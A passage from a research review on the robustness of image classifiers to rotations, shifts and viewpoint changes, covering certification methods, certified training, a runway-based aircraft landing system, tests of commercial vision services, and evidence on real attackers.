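| GeoRobust | estimate | tested on ImageNet | 0.2 s (MNIST), 0.7 s (CIFAR-10) |

The times come from different computers and networks, so only large differences mean much.

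Balunović and colleagues designed DeepG for any combination of transforms, but their experiments combine rotation with scaling, shear and brightness, not with shifts. The obstacle to adding shifts is the number of parts the range must be split into. Cohen and colleagues split a 2-pixel range of shifts along each axis into 0.2-pixel steps, which makes 100 squares, and Super-DeepG certified 98% of MNIST digits in 1.3 seconds each. At that resolution, with rotation in 1-degree steps, the standard attack space of up to 30 degrees and 3 pixels in either direction has 60 × 30 × 30 = 54,000 parts, compared with 60 for rotation alone.

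None of these experiments proves robustness over the standard attack space. GeoRobust comes closest to covering that space, but its result for rotation and shifts is only an estimate.

### Training networks that are easier to certify

How a network is trained strongly affects how many certificates a verifier can find. Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network in several ways and tried to certify it for shifts of up to 2 pixels. They also attacked it with 100 random shifts of each digit. The table gives percentages.

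| Training | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Attack succeeded | Certified by DeepG | Certified with pixel ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7 | 52.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Random shifts | 99.0 | 4.0 | 46.5 | 0.0 |
| Pixel perturbations | 98.9 | 45.5 | 20.2 | 0.0 |
| Random shifts and pixel perturbations | 99.1 | 1.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 |
| Random shifts and DiffAI | 98.0 | 6.0 | 66.0 | 42.0 |

For the network trained on random shifts alone, the attack found errors on 4% of digits and DeepG certified 46.5%, which leaves about half undecided. Adding pixel perturbations to the training lowered the attack's success rate by 3 points but raised the certified share by about 30 points. The extra training may have removed some errors that the attack missed, but it also makes the proof easier, because the slack in the linear bounds acts like the pixel noise that this network tolerates.

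DiffAI is a form of certified training, which computes an upper limit on the loss over a whole region and lowers that limit, instead of attacking each training picture. This makes the network easier to verify. Training with DiffAI made the crude pixel ranges useful here, but DeepG certified fewer digits than it did with pixel-perturbation training.

Cohen and colleagues tested networks trained with CGT, a newer method of certified training for geometric transforms. CGT is meant for FGV, a very fast verifier that uses loose bounds but splits the range into tiny parts. A CGT network for CIFAR-10 had 80.5% accuracy on unaltered pictures. FGV certified 63.2% of pictures for rotations of up to 10 degrees, taking about one second per picture and splitting the range into 100,000 parts, each 0.0002 degrees wide. On a network trained without CGT, FGV never certified more than 23%, however finely it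 split the range, while Super-DeepG certified 65% in 1.9 seconds.

Certified training is therefore no longer needed for high certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Larger datasets remain difficult with or without it. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a CGT network classified only 26% of unaltered pictures correctly, and FGV certified 13% for rotations of up to 5 degrees. Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 pictures on a network without geometric training, taking 3.7 seconds per picture.

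### From flat rotations to camera motion

A camera that turns sideways or tilts forward does more than rotate and shift the picture. The near side of a road sign becomes larger and the far side smaller. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend the bent-line method to such changes of viewpoint. For a flat object, the new position of each point is a ratio,

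$$u=\frac{h_1}{h_3},\qquad v=\frac{h_2}{h_3},$$

where all three terms depend on the camera's motion. In an affine transform, $h_3$ is always 1. Division makes the brightness curves steeper and could break the slope limit if $h_3$ reached zero. Durand and colleagues calculated that this happens only when the camera turns by at least 72 degrees, far outside the ranges they tested.

They certified 76% of MNIST digits for sideways turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees and none for up to 10 degrees. Splitting the range would probably raise the 5-degree and 10-degree figures. They also tested a pilot-assistance classifier that detects whether the runway is visible, and certified 16% of its images for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree.

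Durand and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of vulnerability, but a missing certificate does not support that conclusion. The verifier may have failed because its bounds included an image that no camera movement could produce. This is less likely over a range of 1 degree, where straight lines usually fit the brightness curves well, but only an actual misclassified image would prove that the runway classifier fails.

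## Tests in applications: small natural shifts, a landing system and content moderation

In real use, an image usually moves because the camera did, and nobody chose the movement to cause an error. Studies closer to real use each change some conditions of the standard attack, so their error rates don't measure the same thing as the benchmark figures.

### A frame that moves by one pixel

In their one-pixel tests, Azulay and Weiss applied the same shift to every photo without searching for the worst one. The effect depended heavily on how typical the photo was, which they scored by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. The shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical photos, but it did so for nearly 30% of the least typical ones. They attribute this to photographers framing the same subject in similar ways. Almost every Tibetan terrier in ImageNet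 appears in a centred close-up of its face, so a network can do well in training without learning to recognise a small terrier near the edge of the frame. Security cameras and robots don't compose their pictures, so their rate of changed answers may be closer to 30%.

Blurring the network's responses before it discards positions helped less than one might expect. Azulay and Weiss still saw up to 20% of answers change on unusual photos, because the next step can undo the benefit of blurring. For example, after blurring, a dot might leave responses of 4 and 4 at the positions the network keeps, or 1, 6 and 1 if the dot moves by a pixel. Both add up to 8, but if the next step sets every response below 5 to 0, the totals become 0 and 6.

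Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested newer networks by moving a 224-pixel window over a 256-pixel photo. They used 1,000 ImageNet photos in which the labelled object stays in view at every window position. The table gives the percentage of photos whose predicted label changed, first for a random shift and then for the worst one.

| Network | Random, 1 pixel | Worst, 1 pixel | Random, up to 9 pixels | Worst, up to 9 pixels |
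|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 8.4 | 30.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 14.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 9.5 | 34.8 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 15.8 |
| AFC | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 12.3 |

OpenCLIP was trained on two billion captioned pictures and DINOv2 on a huge unlabeled collection, so very large training sets don't remove the problem. AFC, an alias-free convolutional network, does best here, although its exact guarantee covers only shifts that wrap around the edge. Even within a limit of nine pixels, or 4% of the window's width, searching for the worst shift changed DINOv2's label almost four times as often as choosing one at random.

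The study's headline figure of about 40% comes from a test of image similarity, not labels. Shifman and Weiss also used each network's internal description of a photo to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same category. The worst one-pixel shift changed which picture ranked first for 38% of photos with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP. Several pictures of the same kind of dog can be almost equally similar to a photo, so a very small change can reorder them. Such reordering is a bigger problem for an image search engine than for a classifier.

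Their remedy requires no retraining. The program scores every 140-pixel crop of the picture with a fixed formula and gives the network only the crop with the highest score. If the frame moves by a pixel, the same crop usually wins again, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. A 224-pixel picture has 85 possible crop positions along each axis. If the winner is equally likely to be at any of them, the answer survives every shift of up to $\Delta$ pixels with a probability of at least

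$$\left(\frac{85-2\Delta}{85+2\Delta}\right)^2,$$

which is 91% for one pixel and 42% for nine. In the experiment, the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label on only 1.2% of photos, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. The guarantee covers only whole-pixel shifts, though, and a real camera rarely moves the picture by a whole number of pixels. It doesn't cover rotation either, because rotating a picture changes the pixels in every crop.

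Vision-language models are also sensitive to reframing. Rosenfeld and colleagues made eight versions of each picture by adding or removing a margin of up to 16 pixels. At least one version changed the answer on 18% of images for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Rotation affected documents more than ordinary pictures. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at least one of two 30-degree rotations changed the answer on 26% of document images, compared with 14% on SeedBench. However, some of the document questions concern layout, which a rotation can alter.

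Changed answers can also help identify likely errors. Rosenfeld and colleagues recorded which pictures and questions made small open models change their answers, then used these records to predict when Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right. At 92% precision, the method identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21% using Gemini's own confidence. A developer could run this check without access to the larger model's internals.

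### A system that estimates an aircraft's position

Theau and Ducoffe tested a system that estimates an aircraft's position during landing from a picture of the runway. Such a system could serve as a backup when satellite navigation or the airport's radio guidance fails. It works in three steps:

1. YOLOv8-Pose, a neural network trained on runway pictures, proposes possible runways and marks the four corners of each.
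2. The program keeps the proposal with the highest confidence, provided that this is at least 0.25.
3. A solver compares the corners in the picture with their known positions on the ground and calculates where the camera must be.

The landing system's output is a position in space, so the attacker tries to increase the distance in metres between the calculated and true positions. Theau and Ducoffe count a distance above 1,000 m as a failure. The attacker may change the roll angle and, in some tests, the contrast. Mirrored image content fills the corners that the rotation leaves empty.

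Roll suits this kind of test well because it doesn't change the correct position. When a camera rolls around its line of sight, the picture rotates about its centre and the camera stays where it is, so there isn't the usual doubt about whether a 30-degree rotation preserves the label. Theau and Ducoffe consider up to 5 degrees of roll normal in light turbulence and note that airliners rarely bank by more than 30 degrees.

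Gradient ascent needs a derivative for every step from the angle to the position error. Let $t$ be the attack parameters, $x'$ the altered picture, $c$ the corner positions, $q$ the camera's position and orientation, and $E$ the error in metres. Then

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial t}=\frac{\partial E}{\partial q}\,\frac{\partial q}{\partial c}\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial x'}\,\frac{\partial x'}{\partial t}.$$

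The usual solver doesn't supply the second factor, because it reaches its answer through repeated numerical adjustments. Theau and Ducoffe replaced it with BPnP, a differentiable solver. Both kinds look for the $q$ that minimises the mismatch $M(q,c)$ between the detected corners and the corners a camera at $q$ would see. At the minimum, the slope of $M$ with respect to $q$ is zero. If the corners move slightly, $q$ has to move just enough to keep that slope at zero, which gives

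$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial c}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial q^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial q\,\partial c}.$$

A test on 100 pictures compared APGD, the stronger version of gradient ascent, with random search and GeoRobust. With roll alone and limits between 2 and 30 degrees, APGD did no better than random search, and GeoRobust caused the most failures at every limit. When the attacker could also change the contrast, APGD did worse than random search.

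One test set a time limit and allowed 10 degrees of roll either way and contrast factors from 0.7 to 1.4. The median error levelled off at about 500 m under APGD, but passed 1,000 m within 2 seconds per picture under GeoRobust. GeoRobust had therefore made the system fail on at least half of the pictures.

An engineer who assessed safety with a gradient-based search would also have greatly overestimated how much roll the landing system could tolerate. Theau and Ducoffe looked for the roll limit at which the system failed on 90% of pictures. With GeoRobust, this was about 15 degrees when the aircraft was less than 2,600 m from the runway and about 30 degrees at medium and long distances. With APGD, which uses the gradient, the system usually stayed below that failure rate up to 45 degrees, the largest limit tested.

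### Was the solver to blame?

An inaccurate replacement solver could have made APGD fail, so Theau and Ducoffe compared the replacement, BPnP, with the usual solver on 1,000 pictures. Given the true corners, the usual solver had a median error of 69.6 m and BPnP 69.9 m. With the corners the network detected, the medians were 201 m and 238 m. They concluded that BPnP was a faithful substitute and that APGD failed because it got stuck at local maxima of the error.

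The comparison shows that the solver is not generally inaccurate, but it tests only positions, not derivatives. BPnP also made some very large errors when the detected corners were badly wrong, with a mean relative error of 58.6%. An attacker tries to produce such corners, so the solver could be least reliable in the cases that matter most for the attack.

The scoring rule may also have put APGD, the gradient attack, at a disadvantage. If the network finds no runway, the solver can't run, and Theau and Ducoffe record an error of 5,000 m. Suppose a 12-degree roll lowers the detector's confidence from 0.26 to 0.24, which is below the detection threshold. The recorded error jumps to 5,000 m, but the slope just before the jump reflects only changes in the calculated position, not how close the detection is to disappearing. APGD can therefore cross the threshold only by accident, whereas GeoRobust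 and random search need only try a setting beyond it. An attack that also tried to lower the detector's confidence would show how much of APGD's failure comes from this rule.

The rule also counts finding no runway and reporting a position that is wrong by a kilometre as equal failures, although the first is less dangerous because the system can alert the pilot. The 1,000 m threshold is generous. The median errors in metres and per cent suggest that the typical distance to the runway was about 3.4 km, so a picture could pass with an error of nearly a third of that distance.

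GeoRobust's results aren't proofs either, because a box that it passes over in one round can qualify in a later one and may contain the worst setting. Theau and Ducoffe report that after ten rounds the boxes still under consideration covered less than 20% of the range, and they nevertheless describe the rest as safe. GeoRobust's theory also requires the error to be continuous, which it isn't when the runway detection disappears or the program switches to another proposal. Theau and Ducoffe left out image shifts because of such switches.

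With 100 pictures, a failure rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between APGD and random search may be due to chance. The paper also doesn't report how many settings random search tried. The gap between APGD and GeoRobust is much larger, but it comes from one detector trained on one collection of runway pictures. The experiment extends Engstrom and colleagues' finding to a different kind of output, but it can't show whether other landing systems would behave the same way.

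### Commercial image services

Anyone can test a commercial image service with rotated pictures, but the published tests use few images and mostly large angles. In *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images*, Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2019) rotated 100 street photos through a full circle in steps of 3 degrees. Google's service returned fewer high-confidence labels after small rotations and lost most of them after large ones. Their score counts a label as lost even if a similar one replaces it. In one example, "landmark" became "architecture" at 120 degrees, and both could be correct.

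They also trained a ResNet-50 to estimate the angle and turned each photo upright before submitting it, which restored most of the original labels. Because the network sometimes left a photo upside down, they ran every photo through it twice. A customer can add this step without access to Google's model.

Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai on 100 cat pictures. Their smallest rotation was 45 degrees, which is outside the usual attack space. Microsoft's service labelled only 58 of the unaltered pictures as cats, which means many of its errors on the rotated ones can't be due to rotation. The success rates of nearly 100% that they report are for added noise. The services may have changed since 2019.

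Content moderation is the application where people have the clearest motive to fool a classifier. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google on images altered with seven simple kinds of blur, noise and colour change. Each service accepted some images that it had rejected before they were altered. The study did not test rotations or shifts, so it gives no estimate of how well these services withstand them.

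### What real attackers do

People alter images to get them past automatic filters. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) reports more than 4,000 such images among about four million from two Chinese platforms, with visible distortions such as noise and blurring. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) gives overlaid pictures and patterns as examples of what platforms face. Neither paper describes attackers who calculate the best angle or shift.

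In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue from real-world evidence that attackers rely on simple tactics. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites their work to support the claim that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world attacks on machine learning and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice.

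None of these works documents a real attack that used an optimised rotation or shift. The closest case is the illegal boxing streams that Gilmer and colleagues describe, which involves no search for the best transform. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a picture rotated by 11 degrees to fool a filter looks like any other crooked photo. An attacker who tried ten angles by hand would leave no trace of that in the picture.
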